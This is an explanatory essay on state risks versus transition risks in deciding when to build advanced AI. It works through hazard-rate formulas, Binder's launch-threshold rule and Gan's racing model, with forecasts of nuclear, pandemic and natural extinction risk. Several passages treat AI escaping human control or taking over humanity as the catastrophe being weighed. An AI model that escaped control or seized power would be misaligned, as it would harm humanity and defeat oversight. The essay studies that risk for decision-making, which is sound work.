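# State risks versus transition risks in deciding when to build advanced AI

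## Two kinds of risk and how each adds up

Philosophers and economists distinguish state risks from transition risks when they ask how fast humanity should move toward a powerful new technology. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, the longer rival countries hold nuclear weapons, the greater the total chance that they will fire them. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes.

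The distinction matters for deciding when to build advanced AI, meaning AI that exceeds human experts in nearly all cognitive work. Related terms include AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI. Advanced AI might escape human control and destroy humanity. If it turned out well, it could help defend humanity against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI systems, any of which may strike while humanity waits. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) treats the choice of a date as a trade-off between the two dangers. Each year of delay adds state risk but also gives researchers another year to reduce the transition risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of humanity's destruction.

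Nobody had built advanced AI by December 2026, but the decision about when to build it is no longer hypothetical. Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system on a non-public model from the developer Anthropic and within three days had a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no limit on speed.

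### Asteroids and minefields

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, though a few mentions predate the book. Bostrom used the term "step risk", which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020).

An asteroid strike is a pure example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen. The only remedy is to end the exposure, and sooner is better.

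Crossing a minefield is a pure case of a transition risk. Bostrom pointed out that running across twice as fast does not halve the danger, because the runner treads on the same ground either way. The danger ends once the runner reaches the far side.

Some man-made dangers are state risks. Bostrom's examples of state risk include nuclear war, because the longer countries live with no authority above them, the greater the cumulative chance that they fight one. The EA Forum entry is therefore too quick to suggest that most existential risk (the risk of extinction or some equally permanent ruin) lies in moving to new states. It bases this on Ord's estimates, which attribute most existential risk to man-made dangers, and on the claim that such dangers tend to be transition risks.

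One technology can also bring both kinds of risk. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) recounts that before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists feared the heat might ignite the hydrogen in water and burn off the oceans, though they thought this unlikely. This was a transition risk, because it lay in the detonation itself and the only protection was to get the calculations right beforehand. The same weapons also created the risk of nuclear war, a state risk that has accumulated every year since.

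### From a yearly hazard to a total

To add up a state risk, we need its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a year, the second year's 1 percent applies only to the 99 percent of cases in which the world survived the first year, the third year's to about 98 percent, and so on. The total risk over a century is therefore less than the 100 percent we would get by multiplying 1 percent by a hundred.

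Write h for the hazard rate and s for the chance of having survived so far. In each short interval dt, s falls by h × s × dt. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size shrinks exponentially, so after a time t the chance of survival is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The cumulative risk, meaning the total chance of catastrophe over the period, is what remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−ht)

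A hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a risk of about 9.5 percent over a century. A hazard of 1 percent a year gives about 63 percent, so a tenfold increase in the hazard raises the risk less than sevenfold. The risk depends only on the product of h and t, so a thousand years at 0.1 percent are as dangerous as a hundred years at 1 percent. If the hazard never falls, the risk approaches 100 percent over time, however small the hazard is. If the hazard changes from year to year, the yearly values add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the risk is 1 − e^(−H).

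Hazards from separate sources add in the same way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a year at 1 percent a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Because the cap applies to each company separately, three companies at their caps would bring the cumulative hazard to 0.36 and the year's risk to about 30 percent.

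Ord applies the same reasoning in reverse, estimating the risk of extinction from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in 500 million, so the true risk must be far lower. In a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord put it at under one in 2,000 per century. The argument only works with a long record under roughly constant conditions, so it does not extend to nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

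Ord estimates the risk over this whole century at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten of them. Ord therefore expects the present dangerous period to last a handful of centuries at most, ending when humanity either reduces the risk or is destroyed. But the one in six includes the danger from AI, so it is not an estimate of background risk, the catastrophic risk that would exist if nobody built advanced AI.

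### What preparation changes

A transition risk has no such formula, because it does not depend on how much time passes. Crossing the minefield in five minutes instead of ten is no safer. Waiting a week before crossing can greatly improve the odds, but only if the time is used to prepare, for example by searching for mines with a metal detector.

Bostrom made the same point about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. The danger would depend on how people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasted twenty milliseconds or twenty hours. So a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The value of delay depends on how much safety work people do in that time. One can express this as a rate of safety progress, the proportional speed at which waiting lowers the transition risk.

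Suppose that the transition risk of advanced AI is 20 percent today. (Ord gave humanity an 80 percent chance of surviving the arrival of something more intelligent than itself, if that happens this century.) Suppose also that safety work lowers this risk at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses these two rates for illustration. After ten years, the transition risk is 20 percent × e^(−1), or 7.4 percent, and the background hazard has added 1.0 percent. The chance of surviving both is 0.990 × 0.926, so the cumulative risk is 8.3 percent, compared with 20 percent for launching at once.

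A second decade of waiting would reduce total risk by less than the first, because there would be less transition risk left to remove while the background hazard continued at the same rate. None of the three inputs is a measurement, and the result is sensitive to all of them.

### AI carries both kinds

The example treats AI as a pure minefield, with one crossing and safe ground beyond. But companies build AI as a series of models and deploy each one while they train the next, so Gan assigns it both kinds of risk. A deployed model may do something its makers did not intend, so state risk builds up with each month of use. Each advance adds transition risk because it means training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

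In the companion paper on racing companies, Gan writes the two as a single hazard rate:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the leading model, on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). The term h(F) is the state risk for each month that a model of that capability exists, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both risks.

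Halving the speed of development doubles the months the world spends at each level of capability. With safety knowledge held fixed, this doubles the state term. It leaves the transition term's total unchanged, because that term contributes half as much each month for twice as many months. Only S can make the slower path safer, because developers reach each level after more safety research. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure. A complete pause on stronger models brings the transition term to zero while it lasts, but the models already in use keep adding state risk, at a rate that falls if safety research continues.

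Gan illustrates this with numbers, some based on the AI Futures Project's judgments and others assumed. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.39. State risk and transition risk each contribute half of that hazard. Either half alone would mean a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. Together they make 75 percent rather than 100, just as a 1 percent annual risk does not make catastrophe certain over a century. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

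The even split is one of the assumptions. The larger the share of the risk that comes from having capable models in use, the less a slowdown helps, and nobody has measured that share.

### Which losses are final, and whose count

The value of h also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. An absorbing catastrophe is irreversible, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The term comes from probability theory, where a process that enters an absorbing state never leaves it. *State space of x-risk trajectories* applies it to both existential catastrophe and existential safety, a condition in which society has secured itself for good. Ord defines existential catastrophe similarly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *The Precipice* lists extinction, an unrecoverable collapse and a permanent dystopia as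 such catastrophes.

A recoverable catastrophe may kill very many people, but civilisation can rebuild after it. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe recovered. Someone who counts every disaster of that size will estimate a much higher background hazard than someone who counts only those from which civilisation can never recover, and so will think waiting is more dangerous.

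The probability of an absorbing catastrophe is also unusually hard to estimate. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that measuring a 1 percent chance by experiment might take a thousand trials, and that humanity cannot run even one trial of its own destruction and learn from it. Any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence and argument.

The decision also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only people who already exist count. Nearly all of them will die within a century unless medicine changes greatly, so a technology that might save them is worth a considerable risk. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now, so humanity's survival matters far more than a delay of some years.

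Bostrom has reached different conclusions from the two standpoints. In *Superintelligence*, he took mainly the impersonal view and tended to favour a later arrival of AI. He judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes the person-affecting view and compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". On that view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The two works do not contradict each other, since Bostrom says in the preface to the later one that it sets the impersonal analysis aside.

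The person-affecting view does not always favour speed, either. The notes in *Superintelligence 27* add that once existing people have a fair chance of very long lives by other means, they too have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe and so have less reason to gamble.

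## When waiting is worth its risk

On the impersonal view, the best time to launch advanced AI is the time that gives humanity the greatest chance of surviving. Binder's 2021 model turns this into a rule by assuming that a successful launch ends all further risk, that a failed launch means extinction, and that developers can launch whenever they choose. The last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the same attempts to build advanced AI are worth making even if they might produce nothing, as long as little is lost when that happens.

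### Deriving the rule

Write p for the transition risk at time t, so that 1 − p is the chance that a launch at that moment succeeds. For things to end well, humanity has to survive until t, and then the launch has to succeed. With a constant background hazard h, the chance of both is

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research is getting anywhere, raises the second. In a short interval dt, the first factor falls by the fraction h × dt. The product grows as long as 1 − p rises by a larger fraction than that. Calculus gives the same answer. The derivative of the product is

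e^(−ht) × [(yearly rise in 1 − p) − h × (1 − p)]

which is positive whenever the bracket is positive. So humanity should wait while

(yearly rise in 1 − p) / (1 − p) > h

and launch when the two sides are equal.

In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom puts the optimum at the point where "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard", h. Safety improvement here means the proportional rise in the chance of success, which is easy to confuse with r, the proportional rate at which the risk falls. When the risk is already small, cutting it by another 10 percent hardly changes the chance of success.

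If p falls at a constant rate r, then 1 − p rises by r × p a year, and the condition for waiting becomes r × p > h × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the launch threshold, the level of transition risk at which further waiting stops paying:

p* = h / (r + h)

Only the ratio of r to h matters here. If safety progress runs at a hundred times the background hazard, the threshold is 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. At ten times it is 1 in 11, or 9 percent, and if the two rates are equal it is 50 percent. Today's transition risk, p₀, has no effect on the threshold, but it does determine how long it takes to get there:

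best wait = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

### How long to wait

In the running example, the launch risk p₀ starts at 20 percent and falls at a rate r of 10 percent a year, while the background hazard h is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting a year at the start raises the chance of a successful launch by about 2 percentage points (10 percent of 20). The background hazard takes away about 0.08 points (0.1 percent of 80), so waiting is clearly better. The risk takes 30 years to fall to the launch threshold of just under 1 percent. Launching then gives a 96.1 percent chance of success overall, compared with 80 percent for launching now.

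The decision to wait matters much more than the exact date. Launching after 20 years gives a 95.4 percent chance of survival, and launching after 40 years gives 95.7 percent. Missing the best date by a decade in either direction therefore lowers the chance by less than one percentage point, while launching immediately lowers it by 16 points.

If the background hazard is ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, the threshold rises to 9.1 percent and the wait shortens to about 8 years. Waiting then gives an 84.0 percent chance of success, only 4 percentage points better than launching at once. A government that fears for its own survival would use a higher h than humanity as a whole, and so would launch at a higher risk.

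For waiting to pay at all, today's risk has to be above the threshold, which means that

r > h × (1 − p₀) / p₀

With a 20 percent risk and a 0.1 percent hazard, r has to exceed 0.4 percent a year. This threshold is low, but it rises as the initial risk falls. If the transition risk were only 1 percent today, r would have to exceed 9.9 percent a year, because there would be little risk left to remove.

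The table keeps the 20 percent risk and the 0.1 percent hazard and varies the rate of safety progress.

| Rate of safety progress, per year | Launch threshold | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20% | none | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 16.7% | 36 years | 80.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 79 years | 84.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 98.9% |

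The wait is longest, at about 80 years, when safety improves by about 1.2 percent a year. It is shorter at lower rates because waiting achieves too little to justify a long exposure, and shorter at higher rates because researchers finish most of the work sooner. Bostrom found the same pattern in his version for individual lives. Short waits can still end in very different levels of risk. At 0.5 percent a year, humanity launches at a risk of one in six, having gained almost nothing from the delay, while at 50 percent a year it launches at one in 500. Nobody knows the real rate of improvement, and Gan notes that no one has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

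Binder's model also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile, however well safety research goes. Launching now has an 80 percent chance of success. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving the wait falls to 80 percent after 223 years, so waiting any longer would be worse than launching today, even if the later launch were perfectly safe. At 1 percent a year, the limit is 22 years.

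### Why the years themselves count for so little

The only harm from delay in the model so far is the danger humanity faces in the meantime. But if advanced AI would make life far better, each year without it is also a loss. The model leaves this loss out because it assumes that only the chance of eventual success matters.

The standard argument for the premise comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins by estimating how much is lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have already outlined, a civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations per second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17. If computers can run human minds, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 per second. A second estimate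 doesn't assume that minds can run on computers, and instead has ten billion biological humans living around each star. Even then, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because a catastrophe would forfeit the entire future, while a delay forfeits only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can hardly shift the date of settlement by more than decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long. At that rate, the 16 points gained from a 30-year delay in the running example would justify a delay of 160 million years.

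The launch rule can include the same comparison. If the future lasts a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of its value, which has the same effect as an extra hazard of one in a billion a year. This is negligible next to a background hazard of one in a thousand a year.

Bostrom's argument requires that lives count equally, or nearly so, whenever they occur. He allowed for some discounting of the future, but a constant yearly discount would greatly change the answer. Someone who discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year should add that 1 percent to h, at least if life after success would be vastly better than life before it. This raises the launch threshold to about 10 percent and shortens the wait from 30 years to 7. The argument also depends on the impersonal view, and Bostrom granted that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed.

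Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts counting future people but disputes a different part of the argument. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the future's expected value is only that of four centuries like this one. Removing all of this century's risk would add at most one century's worth of value, because later centuries would remain just as dangerous. On this model, people who think the world is very dangerous have no special reason to think that cutting risk now is enormously valuable.

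Reducing this century's risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is tiny. Thorstad's formula can be applied to an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period. If that period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 1 percent per century, the action is worth about 1.6 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.01 percent instead, the action is worth 160 centuries, but that falls to 27 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries. Thorstad thinks such a drop in risk probably will not happen.

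Binder's model assumes the drop, since a successful launch ends all risk. The timing rule doesn't require an astronomical future. Suppose that the good future after a successful launch would end 10,000 years from now whatever anyone did. A year's delay would then lose about 0.01 percent of it, a tenth of the background hazard in the running example, and the launch threshold would rise only slightly, from 0.99 to 1.09 percent. The rule does require that success make the world substantially safer, because otherwise a launch would add risk without removing any.

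The best wait also depends on what counts as failure. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life on Earth would leave nothing of value behind, but AI systems that took over from humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and on an impersonal view the lives in it could count too. If that civilisation would be worth half as much as a human success, a 20 percent chance of takeover amounts to an expected loss of 10 percent, and the best wait falls from 30 years to 23. For someone who expects it to be worth nothing, the best wait remains 30 years. The size of this correction depends on what AI systems would value and whether they would have experiences, neither of which can be determined from the timing model.

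### When the rates change

The running example holds h and r constant, but in reality both probably vary. The general condition still works when they do, but it only compares launching now with launching a moment later. Suppose that safety research achieves nothing for ten years and then a breakthrough cuts the transition risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. In each of the first nine years, waiting another year adds state risk without reducing the transition risk, so under the condition it is better to launch at once. But waiting the full ten years gives a 94 percent chance of success, compared with 80 percent at the start. The condition is only local, as Binder acknowledges, so a decision-maker who expects a breakthrough has to compare launch dates across the whole period.

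The more usual worry is that progress slows. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, as Bostrom argues, and some of the transition risk may be beyond the reach of any amount of research. Call this irreducible part the floor, f, and suppose that only the risk above it falls at rate r. The condition for waiting is then r × (p − f) > h × (1 − p), and the threshold becomes

p* = f + (1 − f) × h / (r + h)

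If research cannot reduce the risk below a floor of 5 percent, humanity in the running example should launch after about 28 years, when the risk is 5.9 percent, and its overall chance of success is 91.5 percent. With a floor of 10 percent, it should launch after 24 years, at a risk of 10.9 percent, and its chance of success is 87.0 percent. A floor therefore makes the outcome much worse but shortens the wait only a little, because most of the wait is spent removing the risk that research can remove, which is worth doing even if some risk will remain. Humanity should not treat a 1 percent risk as a fixed safety standard, because the risk would never fall that far if it leveled off at 5 percent.

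The background hazard may also change. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of the most advanced kind could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make new bioweapons or by helping to set off a major war. Suppose that after ten years the hazard in the running example jumps from 0.1 to 1 percent a year. The transition risk is 7.4 percent by then, which is above the old threshold of 1 percent but below the new one of 9.1 percent, so the wait should end then, 20 years earlier than planned.

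Gan builds this kind of change into a month-by-month version of Binder's condition. A month's pause is worth taking if it removes more future hazard than standing still adds through the danger from models already in use. At the start of the 18-month scenario, a month of safety research removes about 0.12 from the cumulative hazard still to come, while standing still adds only about 0.002. As the models become more capable, the hazard of standing still rises, and the hazard left to prevent shrinks. A pause therefore easily meets the condition at the start of the scenario but fails it near the end.

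### A gamble that always pays in the end

If the background hazard never falls, humanity should eventually launch however small the chance of success, because waiting forever makes catastrophe almost certain. Suppose the transition risk is 95 percent today and can never fall below 90 percent. With the running example's other numbers, humanity should wait 39 years and then launch, accepting a nine in ten chance of extinction.

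Few people would accept this gamble, and for good reason. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average without advanced AI. The model gives those years no value because it counts only the final outcome. More importantly, it assumes humanity can become safe only by launching.

*What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from *The Precipice*, sets out Ord's idea of a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 more centuries on average. But if it fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90 percent. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds. Institutions for managing these risks, and a better understanding of them, would protect many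 centuries at once, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

If the background hazard falls over time, never launching can be safer than launching. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls by 1 percent of its value each year. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which means a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody ever builds advanced AI. A launch whose risk cannot fall below 10 percent is therefore never worth making.

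In the running example, where the transition risk has no floor, humanity should still launch, but the best date moves from 30 years to about 33. The transition risk by then is 0.7 percent, while never building advanced AI would mean a further 7 percent risk from everything else. Lowering the background hazard by other means therefore spares humanity from having to launch when the transition risk is very high, but launching is still worthwhile once that risk is low enough.

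This reply's weak point is treating a safe world without advanced AI as a complete success. If such a world could achieve only half of what a world with advanced AI could, the 90.5 percent chance of reaching it would be worth about 45 percent of the best outcome, and a launch with a 10 percent floor would again be the better choice. People who agree on every risk in the model can therefore still disagree about whether to launch if they disagree about how much humanity could achieve without advanced AI.

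## How likely the background catastrophes are

The running example assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The launch threshold is almost proportional to this hazard, so someone who overestimates it tenfold will accept nearly ten times too much transition risk.

An estimate of "the risk of nuclear war" can mean the chance that the war happens, that it kills some large share of humanity, or that it kills everyone. In the forecasts below, the use of a nuclear weapon is 80 to 500 times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. The launch rule uses the hazard of absorbing catastrophes, which are those humanity never recovers from. Estimates of extinction risk come closest to this, but they leave out permanent collapses that some people survive.

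### Natural risk

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has survived to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. This method covers every natural hazard, including any that nobody has thought of, which would be missed by adding up the probabilities of asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of *Homo sapiens* lasting the 200,000 years it has would be one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* gives the best-known figure, an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

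All three figures are upper limits. The last, for our genus, is the least secure as a limit for our own species, because a genus can outlive the species in it. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for a species. This is above the limit for the genus but well below 1 in 87,000.

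The main objection is that only a species that has survived can study its own record, so a long record might reflect good luck rather than low risk. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can look back. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, the few species that survived to take the step would have taken it unusually early, and would typically look back on about 1,000 years. Humans look back on 200,000. In this model, correcting for survivorship never raises the limit by more than a factor of two.

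The objection succeeds if the step takes a nearly fixed time, so that no species could complete it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Even at 1 in 87,000 a year, natural risk would be about a hundredth of the hazard in the running example, which is small enough to ignore. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites the limit of 1 in 870,000 and models only human-made risk.

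### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have too short a record for this method. By the one-in-ten standard, 81 years without a nuclear attack rule out only hazards above about 3 percent a year.

Close calls offer some more evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, that the chance of nuclear war was between a third and a half. If every other year since 1945 had been safe, those odds would imply an average hazard of 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year. But Kennedy's figure was also a judgment, as is any estimate of how close a false alarm came to starting a war.

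Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war at about 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at a similar 0.35 percent. Experts have sometimes given higher estimates. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. No attack occurred, which is consistent with a 20 percent chance.

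Most of these figures are for a war of any size. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) about a much larger event, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the probability at 5 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent, or roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

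The estimated risk also depends on events and policy. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert thought six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve it, but gave that network only a 15 percent chance of being set up. A government considering a delay to advanced AI could therefore make the delay safer with such measures, but would need other governments to cooperate.

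Ten million deaths would be little more than a thousandth of humanity. The main evidence on larger losses is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made and debated forecasts from June to October 2022. The table converts the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* into yearly rates, using forecasts for 2030 in the first row and for 2100 in the others. Extinction here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

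| Nuclear outcome | Superforecasters, per year | Nuclear experts, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One weapon kills over 1,000 people | 0.50% | 0.56% |
| Weapons kill over 10% of humanity | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Extinction | 0.001% | 0.007% |

The two groups nearly agree on how likely someone is to use a nuclear weapon, although only four nuclear experts answered that question. Their estimates differ by a factor of two for the deaths of a tenth of humanity and by a factor of seven for extinction, so they disagree mostly about how bad a nuclear war would get.

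Ord's view of the extinction risk is closer to the superforecasters'. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he explains that he had not rated the existential risk higher because there is no known mechanism by which a nuclear war with current arsenals would kill everyone. He also thinks the danger has grown since he wrote *The Precipice*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war, and he expects arsenals to grow once the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons lapses.

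### Pandemics

Natural pandemics have a longer record. Tournament teams most often put the historical rate of diseases that killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 would be 20 to 24 percent. The superforecasters' median forecast was only 3.6 percent and the biorisk experts' was 8.1 percent, mainly because participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep deaths down. Both groups gave about a 1 percent chance of a natural disease killing over 10 percent of humanity by 2100. For extinction, the superforecasters gave 0.0018 percent and the biorisk experts 0.01 percent.

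Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about engineered pathogens. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8 percent chance that one would kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 3 percent. For extinction, the medians were 0.01 and 1 percent. Dividing the medians suggests, roughly, that superforecasters expected about one in 80 such disasters to end in extinction, and experts about one in three. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the experts' figures may not represent the field.

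The newest forecasts concern much smaller outbreaks. In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported a median expert estimate of 0.3 percent a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, before allowing for several hypothetical advances in AI. In 2026, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported a survey of 77 superforecasters and experts on biosecurity and virology. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage was also 0.3 percent. It fell to 0.2 percent after they learned that AI chatbots had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. "Human-caused" here covers laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks.

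A pathogen that killed 100,000 people would have to be about 8,000 times deadlier to kill a tenth of humanity. So the 0.3 percent can't be used as a background hazard in the launch rule, even though it looks like a yearly pandemic risk and is three times the figure in the running example.

### A century's risk and today's

Ord's total of one in six for the century includes a risk of one in ten from AI that its makers have failed to align with human values. The other figures, most of which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses, are:

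- engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- unforeseen human-made risks: 1 in 30
- other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia: 1 in 50
- nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage: 1 in 1,000 each
- natural pandemics: 1 in 10,000

Combined, these come to about 9 percent over the century, or 0.09 percent a year, which is close to the 0.1 percent in the running example.

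That figure is an average over a hundred years. Nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural pandemics together contribute only 0.3 percent over the century, or 0.003 percent a year. Nearly all the rest comes from engineered pandemics, which become easier to cause as biotechnology spreads, and from technologies that people have not yet built or imagined. If Ord is right, the hazard will probably rise from well below 0.09 percent a year today to well above it late in the century.

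If the background hazard is rising, a delay that starts now adds less risk than it would under a constant hazard with the same total over the century, because the early years are safer. Suppose the hazard rises steadily from 0.003 percent a year today to 0.18 percent a year in a hundred years. The century's total risk is about the same as with a constant 0.09 percent a year, but the risk over the first 30 years is about 0.9 percent instead of 2.7 percent.

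Ord warned readers that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objects that even this range is too precise, and that the order of magnitude of some risks may be unknown. Ord has since raised his assessment of nuclear risk. He also now thinks climate change is less dangerous than he did, because the worst emissions path looks unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming expected from a given amount of carbon.

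The launch rule requires an estimate of the risk in a world where nobody builds advanced AI, and neither Ord nor the tournament estimated exactly that. Tournament participants gave overall estimates that included futures with advanced AI. Williams suggests that some biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of their 1 percent belongs to the risk of launching, and counting it as background risk makes waiting look more dangerous than it is.

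### Why informed people differ so much

Skilled forecasters can disagree enormously about nuclear risk, even over a single month. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), eight of them estimated in March 2022 the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent, a factor of four million.

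Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, but for nuclear catastrophe they disagree about what to count. Some tournament participants counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events. Others excluded them because they happened during a world war, or because they killed far less than a tenth of humanity, and so started from zero. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one team found this choice alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

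Estimating the risk of extinction also requires extrapolating from small disasters to one far outside all experience. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data are mostly unreliable at the scale that matters. A nuclear war might kill most people through nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Nobody has been able to test models of nuclear winter, and their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. Some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

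Those who gave low figures also pointed to people in remote places, such as Pacific islands, whom nobody would target. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) makes the general point that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment where humans live. This is a good reason to expect extinction to be much rarer than mass death, but it does not show whether it is ten times rarer or a thousand times rarer.

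Superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views after four months of discussion, even with incentives to persuade each other, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

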